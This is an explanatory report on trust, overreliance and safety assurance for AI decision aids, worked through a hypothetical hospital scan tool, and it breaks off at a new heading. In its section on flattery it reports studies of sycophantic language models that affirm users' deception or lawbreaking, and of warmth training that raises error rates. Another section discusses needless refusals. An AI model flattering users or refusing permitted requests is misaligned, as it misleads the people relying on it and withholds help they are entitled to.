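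Even an accurate display can fail to reduce the total number of missed bleeds. Suppose the tool marks some unflagged scans as "uncertain", and 12 of its 20 misses are among them. Doctors read the marked scans carefully and accept only 20% of the wrong all-clears. But they read the unmarked scans less carefully and accept 70% of the wrong all-clears there. The department then misses 2.4 bleeds in the first group and 5.6 in the second, a total of 8, which is the same as without the display. Testing only the marked scans would show a big improvement.

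### Forced reflection and warnings

Another approach is to make users do some of the work. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies of partial explanations, which give only part of the reasoning. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions in both studies. Neither task is much like reading a scan, and a path or a spelling is easier to check than a diagnosis.

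Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three features directly. They recruited 400 online workers, who answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Each person answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model, then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad came up about equally often. A control group saw it unaltered, and the others saw one of these versions:

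- a disclaimer at the end, asking the reader to verify the information
- red and pink highlighting on words that the model had been unsure of
- an argument that led to the answer without stating it

The table gives the results for the logic questions. The last column applies the hospital's formula to the ratios to show what each mixture of gains and losses would mean at the hospital. This column isn't part of the study.

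| Version of the advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Missed bleeds with these ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.66 | 0.44 | 21.1 |
| With disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 18.0 |
| With highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 21.6 |
| Answer left unstated | 0.58 | 0.63 | 20.0 |

All three features made people more willing to keep a right answer or reject a useless one. But highlighting and unstated answers also seem to have made people ignore more good advice, although both effects could be due to chance. People became more cautious in general, and only the disclaimer gave a clear overall improvement.

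Bo and colleagues score this by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. Highlighting scores a little better than unaltered advice (1.35 against 1.17), but it would do a little worse with the hospital's weights. Neither difference is large enough to mean much. Still, a feature can improve a published reliance score while increasing the number of people harmed, so a team should put the two rates into its own formula before trusting the score.

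The results also changed with the task. On the jars, people had to finish a calculation to get the unstated answer, and many didn't. When any move towards the advice was counted as reliance, leaving the answer unstated cut the use of helpful advice from 91% to 67% and raised the rejection of unhelpful advice from 15% to 43%. The disclaimer made no clear difference to the overall score on this task. On the logic questions, people's confidence grew more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one, so asking users how sure they feel is a poor way to find out which features work.

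The disclaimer asking people to check the answer worked and is easy to add, but each participant saw only four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time, and a hospital doctor would see it on thousands of scans. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a June 2026 research review that found warning labels may be a weak safeguard for AI advisers that organisations provide. The hospital could add a warning, but it shouldn't count on fewer missed bleeds until it has measured a reduction after several months of use.

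Bo and colleagues point out that asking people to answer before they see the advice is itself a way of making them think. The hospital could therefore use another design, in which the tool hides its result until the doctor has recorded a first reading.

### Flattery, warmth and a human manner

The features discussed so far are meant to improve how people rely on a system, even if they fail. Other features make people trust or like a system without making it more accurate, and flattery is the best studied of these. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing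 to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. Participants still trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again.

That last result is a problem for anyone who uses trust as a target. A developer that compared two versions of a chatbot by users' trust, or by how many came back, would pick the more flattering one. The data also leave out the other person in the quarrel, who may now never get an apology. Cheng and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts, where it is hard to say what the correct answer is, but the harm from the same behavior would be easy to measure at the hospital. If the scan tool were given each doctor's first reading and always agreed with it, it would never annoy the doctors by disagreeing, and the department would miss 28 bleeds a year.

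In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a model can be made warmer without becoming less accurate. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer tone in a way meant to keep their content, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

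The warm models made more mistakes on all four. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge, with an average rise of 7.43. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above that average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to about 11 when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question.

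Retraining can damage a model regardless of tone, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the original models or better. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. Warmth is therefore the likely cause, although the warm and cold texts may have differed in other ways.

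The models were GPT-4o and four smaller open ones, all now well behind the best, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in current systems. Standard tests would probably miss the fault in those systems too. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in the smallest model on one test. A developer that treated tone as a matter of style and reran only those tests would have found nothing wrong. It would be safer to treat a change of tone like any other change to the model, and to repeat the accuracy tests with users who are upset or mistaken.

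A confident, expert manner can have a similar effect on users. In their paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues list citations, neat structure and assertive phrasing among the features that make a language model seem authoritative, and argue that people mistake polish for reliability. None of these features is bad in itself. A citation, for example, lets readers check a claim, but it also earns trust from readers who never click on it. Designers can find out which effect is stronger by planting wrong answers and testing whether people accept more of them in the polished version.

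### False alarms and needless refusals

Safety measures can have the opposite fault, making a system nominally more careful but so tiresome that people ignore it. The hospital's figures so far have left out false alarms. Suppose the department takes 10,000 head scans a year, of which 9,500 show no bleed, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of those. It would then raise 475 false flags and 480 correct ones, so about half its flags would be right.

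The supplier then offers a more sensitive setting. It finds 490 bleeds instead of 480 but flags 20% of the normal scans, which makes 1,900 false flags, so only about one flag in five is right. If doctors responded to flags and all-clears as before, the department would miss 8.9 bleeds a year, down from 12.8. But people misled by a system's errors may start to ignore its good advice too. If doctors dismissed 3% of correct flags instead of 1%, the department would miss 18.7 bleeds a year, which is over the hospital's limit. The setting is acceptable only if doctors dismiss no more than about 2.2% of correct flags.

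A supplier testing the tool alone would see only the ten extra bleeds. The hospital has to measure *d* at the new setting after doctors have worked with the false alarms for a while. It should also count the time doctors spend on false flags. At two minutes each, the new setting would add nearly 48 hours of doctors' work a year.

The scan tool refuses a scan, marking it "not analysed", when the image is unlike those in its training data. Ideally it would refuse only when it was about to miss a bleed. The doctor would then have no all-clear to defer to, and would catch 16 of the 20 bleeds the tool would have missed. In practice, a strict filter also refuses many scans that the tool would have got right. If it refused 10% of all bleeds at random, the department would miss 14.3 a year, and at 20% it would miss 15.8. The hospital can therefore accept some needless refusals, up to roughly one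 bleed in seven.

For a chatbot, this sum requires knowing what users do after a refusal. Someone who asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller and is refused may phone a pharmacist, or may guess. Developers can at least report a model's refusal rates for both harmless and harmful requests. The study of warm models measured refusals only for harmful requests, and found that warm and original models refused them at similar rates. That was enough to check that the retraining hadn't weakened the models' safeguards, which was the test's purpose. It would be misleading as a safety score, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly.

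Even good safety features can make users somewhat less satisfied. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, all three features made the advice seem less helpful, including the disclaimer, which had improved people's decisions on the logic questions. Highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate, though its quality hadn't changed. A team that chose features by user satisfaction would have kept the unaltered advice.

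### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers a Tesla within its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. The driver is supposed to keep watching the road and take over when necessary. In August 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control had driven into scenes where emergency vehicles were present.

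NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half, for instance because the other driver was to blame or there was too little information, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally turned off the automatic steering. The investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system appeared to have played a part.

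NHTSA's explanation was that Autopilot's checks on whether the driver was paying attention were too weak for the wide range of conditions it would operate in, and that drivers expected more of it than it could do. NHTSA also criticised two other design choices. The name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control, whereas other manufacturers tend to use words like "assist". The automatic steering switched itself off when the driver adjusted the wheel, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the steering. All of these choices made the car more impressive or less annoying to drive, but they also raised its equivalent of *w*, the chance that nobody catches the system's error.

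In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a safety update that was bound to irritate people. The update added more prominent alerts and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla didn't agree with the analysis by the regulator, NHTSA. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened another into whether the update was enough, because updated cars had kept crashing. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

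In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman and badly injured her companion. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had been looking for the phone he had dropped. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, most of it punitive. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, in nearly 2.9 million cars, after reports that it had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department ruled that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and in February 2026 it said the company had stopped using the name to market cars in the state.

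NHTSA's figures don't show how many crashes there would have been if the same people had driven the same roads without Autopilot. Tesla has long argued that its cars crash less often per mile with the system on, but that comparison is weak because people mostly use Autopilot on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. Autopilot may still have prevented more crashes than it caused. Even if it did, the 211 frontal crashes were avoidable, and the benefit did not depend on the design choices that NHTSA criticised, such as the name "Autopilot".

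### Limit first, then reliance

For the scan tool, a sensible procedure is to fix the safety limit before looking at any design, discard the designs that break it, and choose among the rest by their effect on reliance. Trust scores come last. Suppose the hospital tests four versions of the screen:

| Version | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Missed bleeds | If the tool's misses doubled |
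|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present screen | 0.80 | 0.75 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Redesigned screen | 1 | 0.125 | 18 | 36 |
| Flags with explanations | 0.90 | 0.60 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| First reading before the result appears | 0.75 | 0.90 | 11.6 | 17.0 |

The redesigned screen is ruled out. The present screen and the one with explanations are tied at 12.8, so the choice between them depends on reliance rather than the limit. Doctors using the present screen depend less on the tool's all-clears. If a software update doubled the tool's misses to 40, the department would miss about 20.6 bleeds with the present screen and 23.1 with explanations. Both figures are far too high, but the present screen leaves more margin for error. The version that asks for a first reading does best on both counts.

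The hospital should treat these totals as rough estimates. A self-reliance of 0.75 measured on 40 cases could actually be 0.60, in which case the present screen would miss 15.2 bleeds a year, just over the limit. With a first reading, the corresponding low estimate for self-reliance is about 0.77, which would mean 13.7 missed bleeds a year. The hospital also has other limits to check. The best version in the table would fail if first readings slowed the department so much that doctors no longer reached every unflagged scan within an hour.

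An obvious objection is that this puts safety first only in name, because people won't use a system they don't trust, and people can die as a result. A doctor who ignores the scan tool misses 28 bleeds a year, which is worse than any design in the table. Part of the answer is that the limit applies to doctor and tool together, so every dismissed flag counts against a design just as every wrong all-clear does. The objection is stronger against a limit on the tool alone, which a supplier could meet with a product that everyone ignored.

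But the totals in the table assume that doctors keep the tool switched on. If they found first readings so tedious that they turned it off for 30% of scans, the department would miss 16.5 bleeds a year. The present screen, in use for 95% of scans, would miss 13.6, so the less careful design would be safer. The hospital should therefore count the bleeds missed in all its patients, including those whose doctor had turned the tool off. If a good design fails to meet the limit only because doctors dislike using it, making it more pleasant to use improves safety, and trust scores and interviews can show what to fix.

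The choice is harder when no available design meets the limit. If the hospital could have only the redesigned screen, applying the procedure strictly would leave doctors working alone, and they would miss 28 bleeds a year instead of 18. The hospital should use the tool anyway, record that it is over its limit, and set a date for getting back under it. It should not raise the limit to 18, because then nobody would have a reason to look for a better screen.

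Those ten fewer missed bleeds are a net figure, because doctors using the tool would also miss 14 bleeds that they would have found without it. Until a better screen is available, the hospital could have a second doctor read the unflagged scans of the patients most at risk without seeing the tool's result.

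## Dividing the work in a multidisciplinary team

Even the formula for missed bleeds needs input from several professions. The supplier's machine-learning engineers know how many bleeds the tool finds. A human factors specialist, who studies how people work with equipment, can measure how often doctors accept a wrong all-clear. Radiologists decide which scans actually show a bleed. These people also use "trust" and "safety" in different senses, often without noticing.

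### What each profession means by the two words

In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, by Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, four experts from different fields each describe how their field understands trust in AI. Computer scientists treat it as a set of properties, such as robustness and fairness, that they can define and measure. Sociologists see it as a way for people to act without knowing everything and, like Schneier, they separate trust in a person from trust in an institution. Philosophers hold that a trusted party must answer for what it does. The EU's AI Act is based on the assumption that reducing risks will lead to trust. According to *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), psychologists distinguish cognitive trust, a judgement of competence, from affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond.

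The table applies these ideas to people who might work on the scan tool. Most of the entries on safety are inferences from each group's responsibilities.

| | What they bring | "Trust" tends to mean | "Safety" tends to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | Ways the whole department could harm a patient | A reason why somebody might stop checking | Risk below an agreed limit |
| Machine-learning engineers | The tool's error rates, by scanner and patient group | Measurable properties of the tool | Few errors, even on unusual scans |
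| Human factors specialists | Experiments on when doctors follow the tool | An attitude that should match the tool's reliability | Few errors by doctor and tool together |
| Designers | The screen, and what doctors notice on it | Confidence that grows with use and understanding | A product that doesn't confuse people into mistakes |
| Lawyers | Duties, contracts and liability | A purpose of the law, which regulates risk to achieve it | Compliance, and somebody liable for failures |
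| Social scientists | How staff and patients behave, and whom the project has overlooked | A relationship with people and institutions | Freedom from injury, and from harms such as discrimination |
| Domain experts, such as radiologists and nurses | What counts as a bleed, and how the ward works at 3 a.m. | Whether to act on this result for this patient | No harm to the patients in their care |
| Affected people, such as patients | What a missed bleed costs, and what risk they would accept | Someone who acts in their interest and answers for mistakes | Not being hurt, and being treated fairly |

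Suppose the supplier announces that a software update is safe. The machine-learning engineer takes this to mean the tool still misses 20 bleeds in 500. The safety engineer assumes somebody has checked whether doctors still read the unflagged scans. The lawyer assumes the update doesn't change the design enough to create new legal duties. All three could approve the update at the same meeting, although only the machine-learning engineer's assumption is true.

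### What practitioners and affected people want

For their Swedish bachelor's thesis, *Finding differences in perspectives between designers and engineers to develop trustworthy AI*, Larsson and Jönelid (2023) interviewed three designers and three engineers about self-driving cars. Both groups rated safety as highly important, but they disagreed about what would make a car trustworthy. The engineers were willing to trust it once it had passed the relevant tests, while the designers wanted to see it in wide use first, for about a year according to one of them. The engineers also saw little need to explain the car's decisions to the people inside. One said that the vehicle needs certification but the user "does not need to know how it works". One designer objected to having no control over the data the car collects.

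Larsson and Jönelid found agreement on how important safety is, but they did not compare how much risk people would accept. Two people could both call safety their top priority and still want different limits, such as 5 and 25 missed bleeds a year. The differences they found on other topics may reflect individuals more than professions, because there were only six interviews, mostly with academics.

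Larsson and Jönelid found that teams often develop transparency for developers separately from transparency for users. They recommend that engineers and designers develop both together, with users involved. Otherwise, at the hospital, a technical log could correctly record that a scan never reached the tool while the doctor's list showed only a blank.

*Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven people affected by AI-supported decisions, five of them as job applicants. Both groups said other people shaped their trust more than the system's features did. Practitioners talked about whether users trust the team behind a system and whether other users recommend it. Affected people cared about who was using the system on them, and one said those users should at least disclose that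 they use it. Five of the seven also said the value of a certificate depends on who issues it.

Practitioners and affected people wanted different things from transparency. Some practitioners stressed openness about their own work, such as how they prepared the data, but none of the affected people mentioned this. One affected person doubted that explanations would help, because anyone with time to study them could have made the decision without the AI. Practitioners wanted to teach the public about AI in general, while affected people wanted knowledge they could act on. Both groups wanted more interaction with the system, but practitioners wanted to explore it and affected people wanted to challenge its decisions.

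A supplier that asked only its own staff what patients need might therefore write a leaflet about how the tool learned to recognise bleeds, when patients might prefer to know who reads their scan and how to ask for a second reading. Vereschak and colleagues also cite research in which people working on AI rated responsible-AI values as less important, on average, than the public did. Their sample was small and recruited partly through friends and colleagues. Four of the seven affected people had a background in computing or engineering, so their views may differ from those of a typical patient.

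In the interviews for *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (Sheir, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), the most important requirement for users' trust was that developers be accountable for what their systems do. The interviews asked developers, users and others about robots that look after coats in a cloakroom or grip objects, and about drones that deliver parcels. The paper's table describes 20 participants, but the labels on their quotations run up to 12 developers and 12 users, so the exact number is unclear. One participant would happily use a robot cloakroom if the operator promised to replace a lost coat within ten days, which would mean trusting the operator rather than the robots.

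Developers were less sure where their responsibility ends. One worried that others might use drones to kill people. Some thought that once they had tested a system and stated its limits, the people who deployed it should be responsible for how they used it. This division of work is reasonable, but it can leave an injured person with nobody who accepts responsibility. If the tool misses a bleed in a child, the supplier can say it tested the tool only on adults, and the hospital can say this limit wasn't shown on the screen.

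Sheir and colleagues judged the importance of each idea partly by how many interview passages they had assigned to it, which also depends on what the interviewers asked. Most participants were white men, and many were discussing robots they had seen only in a short video. The study is better evidence that people want someone to be accountable than that accountability would change whether they used a system.

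### Ways to work across the differences

A team can agree on what its words mean, let each field keep its own meaning, or look for principles that everybody accepts.

The three MULTITTRUST workshops, held in 2023 and 2024, came closest to a shared vocabulary. They brought together computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers, sociologists and others to discuss trust in teams of people and AI. Tielman and colleagues, who report the results, wanted participants to understand each other's meanings rather than settle on one definition. They separate trust from trustworthiness, and ask whether the trusting party and the trusted party are each a person, an AI system or a whole team. This distinguishes, for example, doctors' trust in a tool from their trust in the manager who bought it.

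This helps people notice when they are arguing about different things and write claims precise enough to test. But it takes time, and new terms can start new disputes. For example, the workshops used "artificial trust" for an AI system's estimate of whether it can rely on a person. Some researchers object that only humans can trust, and the idea worries people who don't want a machine to class them as untrustworthy. Doctors might well object to a scan tool that kept a score of their reliability.

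Shared terms don't remove all confusion. Tielman and colleagues cite Lee and See for the view that trust can be a behaviour, although Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Tielman and colleagues also leave open whether it makes sense to compare a score for a system's trustworthiness with answers to a questionnaire about trust.

Tropmann-Frick and colleagues prefer to treat trust as a "boundary concept", one loose enough for several fields to share while each keeps its own interpretation. The team can start work without agreeing on a definition, and no field's concerns get lost. For example, the team would still consider the philosopher's question of who is responsible for a missed bleed alongside the computer scientist's metrics.

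Team members may wrongly think they agree. They might all decide that the tool must earn doctors' trust. The engineers would then improve its accuracy, the designers would make the screen friendlier, and nobody would check whether doctors still read the unflagged scans. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues recommend joint evaluation and review across disciplines, but they don't explain how to decide when two interpretations of trust favour different designs. Their paper is a short argument, and they haven't tried the idea on a project.

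Beth Coleman's group at the University of Toronto searched for common principles of trust. It began with ten members from fields including computer science, criminology, psychology and public policy. One of them, Rachel Katz, doubted that humans can trust AI at all, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI working group investigating the concept of trust from across disciplinary perspectives*. In 2026 the institute presented a white paper, led by Coleman, that compares how disciplines understand trust and identifies six principles governing how people build, maintain and break it.

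People can accept the same principle even if they define trust differently. Katz could agree with the white paper that reliable performance alone is not enough, and still deny that anyone can trust a machine. But a team can't work out from this principle what else to measure, or how much of it is enough.

Another group may arrive at different principles, and Everett and colleagues have their own set of six. They hold that people infer trust, that it is distinct from trustworthiness and from trusting behaviour, and that it concerns morality as well as performance. The other three are that trust depends on the particular AI, on the individual and on people's strategic motives. A team that adopted either set would still have to turn it into measures and thresholds.

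The hospital could use all three approaches at different times. While the team looks for possible harms, a loose idea of trust helps because it lets everybody raise what worries them. The team can then use principles to check for anything it has missed. Once the team starts writing requirements, it needs fixed terms, and it should usually replace the word "trust" with a statement of who does what.

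### A shared table

Many people may contribute to a requirement, but one person should lead it. The safety engineer could lead on the overall limit, the machine-learning engineer on the tool's own miss rate, and the human factors specialist on how doctors rely on it. Designers would lead on the screen, and lawyers on the contract and legal duties. Radiologists would decide what counts as a bleed. Social scientists would find out which groups of patients and staff the project has overlooked, and patients' representatives would help set the overall limit.

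The team can then keep its requirements in one table that everybody uses. Three rows for the scan tool might look like this:

| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and tool together find almost every bleed | Missed bleeds in a year, counted from patients' later scans and records | At most 15 of 500 | The hospital's safety engineer |
| Doctors notice when the tool has missed a bleed | Bleeds that doctors catch in a test on 100 that the tool missed, mixed with normal scans | At least 59, as evidence that they catch at least half | The human factors specialist |
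| The supplier reports any rise in the tool's miss rate | Time between the supplier's discovery and its report | At most a week | The supplier's quality manager |

Each owner should be a named person, so that a patient or doctor with a complaint knows whom to ask. Owners share the work with others. In the second row, for example, the supplier's engineers provide the scans that the tool missed, and radiologists confirm that each shows a bleed. In the third row, the hospital can't see when the supplier discovered a problem, so its lawyer should add a contract clause giving the hospital access to dated test results.

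Razin and Alexander argue in *Developing AI Trust* (2024) that users, regulators and other stakeholders need different tests because trust depends on relationships and context. The hospital could add rows for these groups, but it should avoid giving two groups different thresholds for the same claim.

Somebody must also be able to stop a release, and that person's bonus or deadline shouldn't depend on it. The safety engineer could have a veto if the system fails a threshold or nobody has tested it, and the lawyer could have one if the release would be illegal. Other members could demand a recorded discussion instead, because the hospital might never release anything if all eight groups had a veto. No owner should be able to change a threshold alone, and patients' representatives should have to agree before the limit of 15 is raised.

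A veto can harm patients. If the safety engineer blocks an update, doctors keep using the present version and miss about 12.8 bleeds a year. If the engineer blocks the tool's first release, doctors work without it and miss 28. Anyone who uses a veto should have to state what doctors will use in the meantime and how many bleeds they are likely to miss.

### Recording disagreement

Team members will still disagree, and some disputes become easier once they write down their predictions. Suppose a designer wants the screen that asks for a first reading, but the head of department expects doctors to turn the tool off because of it. The department misses 11.6 bleeds a year with this screen and 28 without the tool. If doctors turn the tool off for a share *x* of scans, and bleeds are equally common among those scans, then:

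missed bleeds = 11.6 + 16.4*x*

That is fewer than the 13.6 with the present screen if doctors turn the tool off for less than about 12% of scans. The team can record both predictions and the 12% threshold, then run a trial for a few months to see which prediction was right.

The team can't settle every dispute with data. If patients' representatives want a limit of 10 missed bleeds and managers want 15, they may agree on the facts but disagree about how much money the hospital should spend to prevent harm. The team should then record who decided, why, and when they will reconsider, along with the objection in the objectors' own words. If a patient later comes to harm in the way the objectors predicted, the hospital can look up why it rejected their warning.

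### How the division of work fails

A company that treats trust as a matter of image may leave it to the marketing department. A brochure promising that the scan tool rules out bleeding, for example, would widen the tool's intended purpose under the AI Act and could undo the human factors specialist's work with doctors. The safety engineer and the lawyer should read the brochure before the company publishes it.

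Safety staff often have less influence if they join late. An engineer who analyses hazards before anyone has built the doctor's list can ask for the "not analysed" label. If the analysis starts a week before release, the supplier may offer to fix the list in next year's version and put a warning in the manual until then. Patients who are consulted late may likewise be able to comment on the wording of a leaflet but not on the limit of 15.

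A team may also wrongly assume that appointing an ethicist takes care of ethics. EN 18274, a European standard on the competence of AI ethicists, could help a hospital decide whom to appoint. But even a competent ethicist can't do much about a bad requirement if they see the design only after the contract is signed and aren't responsible for any row in the table.

These failures are plausible, but there is very little evidence linking a team's composition to results. None of the interview studies compared teams with different members and then counted errors or injuries. Balayn and Yurrita (2025) interviewed 71 practitioners about collaboration in the supply chains behind language models. Even with a sample that large, interviews can show how people work together, but not whether a different team would have built a safer system. The main argument for including each profession is therefore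 that its members know something the others don't.

Larsson and Jönelid suggest comparing the views of a mixed team that has attended an ethics workshop with those of a team that hasn't. Comparing how well teams foresee problems would be more informative. A supplier could ask several mixed groups and several groups of engineers to look for hazards in the same design, and later count how many of the faults found in use each group had predicted.

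## Judging whether the requirements are met, before and after release

The hospital's team now has a table of requirements, each with a threshold and an owner. Even if the scan tool meets every requirement, someone still has to consider the evidence as a whole and decide whether to start using it, because the results may depend on one another in undocumented ways, or the table may omit a danger. They then have to keep checking the tool once it affects real patients.

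### The assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes a definition of it as a "reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence". Engineers call an assurance case about safety a *safety case*. Sujan et al. (2016) note that operators of petrochemical plants have to submit one to their regulator.

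An argument that a system meets its requirements starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough for a test result or a record to support it. The argument also explains why the smaller claims are together enough to support the main one. A folder of test reports has evidence but no argument, so a reader can't tell whether anything is missing.

The main claim also needs limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under specific constraints. The hospital should make the second kind of claim, that doctor and tool together miss at most 15 of 500 bleeds a year on adult scans from scanner makes the supplier tested.

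Engineers use *defeater* for a doubt that would undermine the case if it proved true. Suppose doctors caught 65 of the 100 bleeds in the hospital's test, above the pass mark of 59. A critic might show that ten of those scans contained no bleed, so the result is wrong. The critic might instead point out that every doctor took the test on a quiet morning, which makes even a correct result weak evidence about nights. Or the critic might challenge the claim directly with records showing that doctors caught only 6 of the tool's 20 misses last year. The author can answer a doubt with more evidence or narrow the claim. Otherwise, the author should record in the case that the doubt remains and who accepted it.

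A short version of the hospital's case could look like this:

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The tool misses at most 20 of 500 bleeds | The supplier's test | The supplier left out scans on which specialists disagreed |
| Safety | A scan the tool hasn't processed never looks like a negative one | Proofs and tests of the doctor's list | Another program copies the list and drops the "not analysed" label |
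| Safety | A doctor reads every unflagged scan within an hour | Times in the department's records | The records show when a doctor opened the scan, not whether they read it |
| Reliance | Doctors catch at least half of the tool's misses | The test on 100 such bleeds | Doctors read more carefully when they know it is a test |
| Reliance | Doctors dismiss at most 5 of 480 correct flags | The department's records | False alarms increase and doctors start ignoring flags |

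The safety branch can't support the main claim without the reliance branch. Alone, it shows only that the tool misses no more than 20 bleeds, which is over the limit of 15. The total falls to 15 because doctors catch half of those 20 and dismiss no more than 5 correct flags, and both figures come from the reliance branch. If doctors caught only 40% of the tool's misses, the total could be 17, which would make the main claim false even if every claim in the safety branch were still true.

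A supplier's safety case may well cover only the safety branch, since the supplier doesn't control how doctors work. If a hospital filed that case as its own, it would leave out the part that brings the hospital under its limit.

### Cases that cover more than safety

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case that is balanced, integrated and grounded. *Balanced* means that it covers safety alongside other ethical issues, such as privacy and equity, and states the trade-offs between them. *Integrated* means that its social, ethical and technical arguments connect, so a reader can trace a promise to patients down to a test of the model. *Grounded* means that it follows long-established safety practice, such as paying attention to context and keeping effort in proportion to the risk.

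The model is only one part of such a case. AMLAS, an existing method for machine-learning components, has six stages that run in parallel with development. Chance and colleagues note that its safety requirements are always based on the model's performance and robustness. Those requirements suit the claim about the tool's 20 misses, but the claims about doctors need a different kind of argument, which is why Habli and colleagues insist on covering the whole system.

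The Alan Turing Institute's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) is a method and an open-source tool for building an assurance case for whatever goal a team chooses. The team states the goal and the context of use, then groups its claims and evidence into strands. It also writes down its assumptions and justifies its choices, such as why it picked one metric over another. *Fair by design* (2024) uses TEA to argue that AI which supports clinical decisions is fair, and *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies it to a computer model of UK airspace. *Fair by design* stresses that the case should help the people affected by a system understand and evaluate its makers' claims.

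The BIG argument is probably the better choice where goals compete. For example, the hospital has to keep records for years to find out which bleeds it missed, and patients may not want it to. If a single case covers both safety and privacy, somebody has to defend the compromise. TEA is better for a goal that a safety case might neglect, or for readers outside the project. The hospital could use it to argue that the tool doesn't miss a larger share of bleeds in one ethnic group than in another.

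The freedom to choose the goal is also TEA's weakness. A supplier could build an excellent case that its tool is fair and another that it is transparent, without writing one about missed bleeds. If fairness means equal miss rates across ethnic groups, a tool that missed half of the bleeds in every group would be fair.

### Cases written to confirm

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–05. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry that reported in 2009, said in a speech that this produced a large amount of paperwork describing the aircraft as safe "when manifestly it was not". According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the inquiry found that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Drawing up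 the safety case became a tick-box exercise, and the inquiry judged the result "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Leveson, co-author of the STPA Handbook, has criticised safety cases in general because an author whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop on finding enough. Wilkinson, who reviewed her paper, thought it gave too much space to Nimrod and too little to researchers who have pointed out the benefits of safety cases, but agreed that there is no rigorous evidence on how well safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented one. Sujan et al. also cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases help regulators.

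Haddon-Cave's inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". The new name may remind authors to look for danger, but it doesn't change who pays them. The inquiry also found that the cases were too long and that contractors routinely wrote them with little input from operators, so it would be more practical to have the people who run the system write short ones. Leveson would have analysts look for ways a system is unsafe, as they do in STPA.

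The hospital could combine these by appointing a critic who didn't write the case and whose task is to argue that the department will miss more than 15 bleeds. The critic could readily point out that the doctors' self-reliance score is based on so few bleeds that the department could already be over the limit. A good critic might also have caught the mismatched pass mark in the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake. The supplier shouldn't choose the critic, for the same reason that it shouldn't be the only one to judge its own evidence.

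The Nimrod's 30 years of flying provided real evidence, but about the aircraft when it was younger. Haddon-Cave lists ignoring ageing among the faults of safety cases. The safety of an AI tool can also change over time, because suppliers update the software, hospitals replace their scanners, and doctors get used to the tool and check it less. Even a sound safety case therefore needs evidence from use.

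### Staged release as a test of reliance

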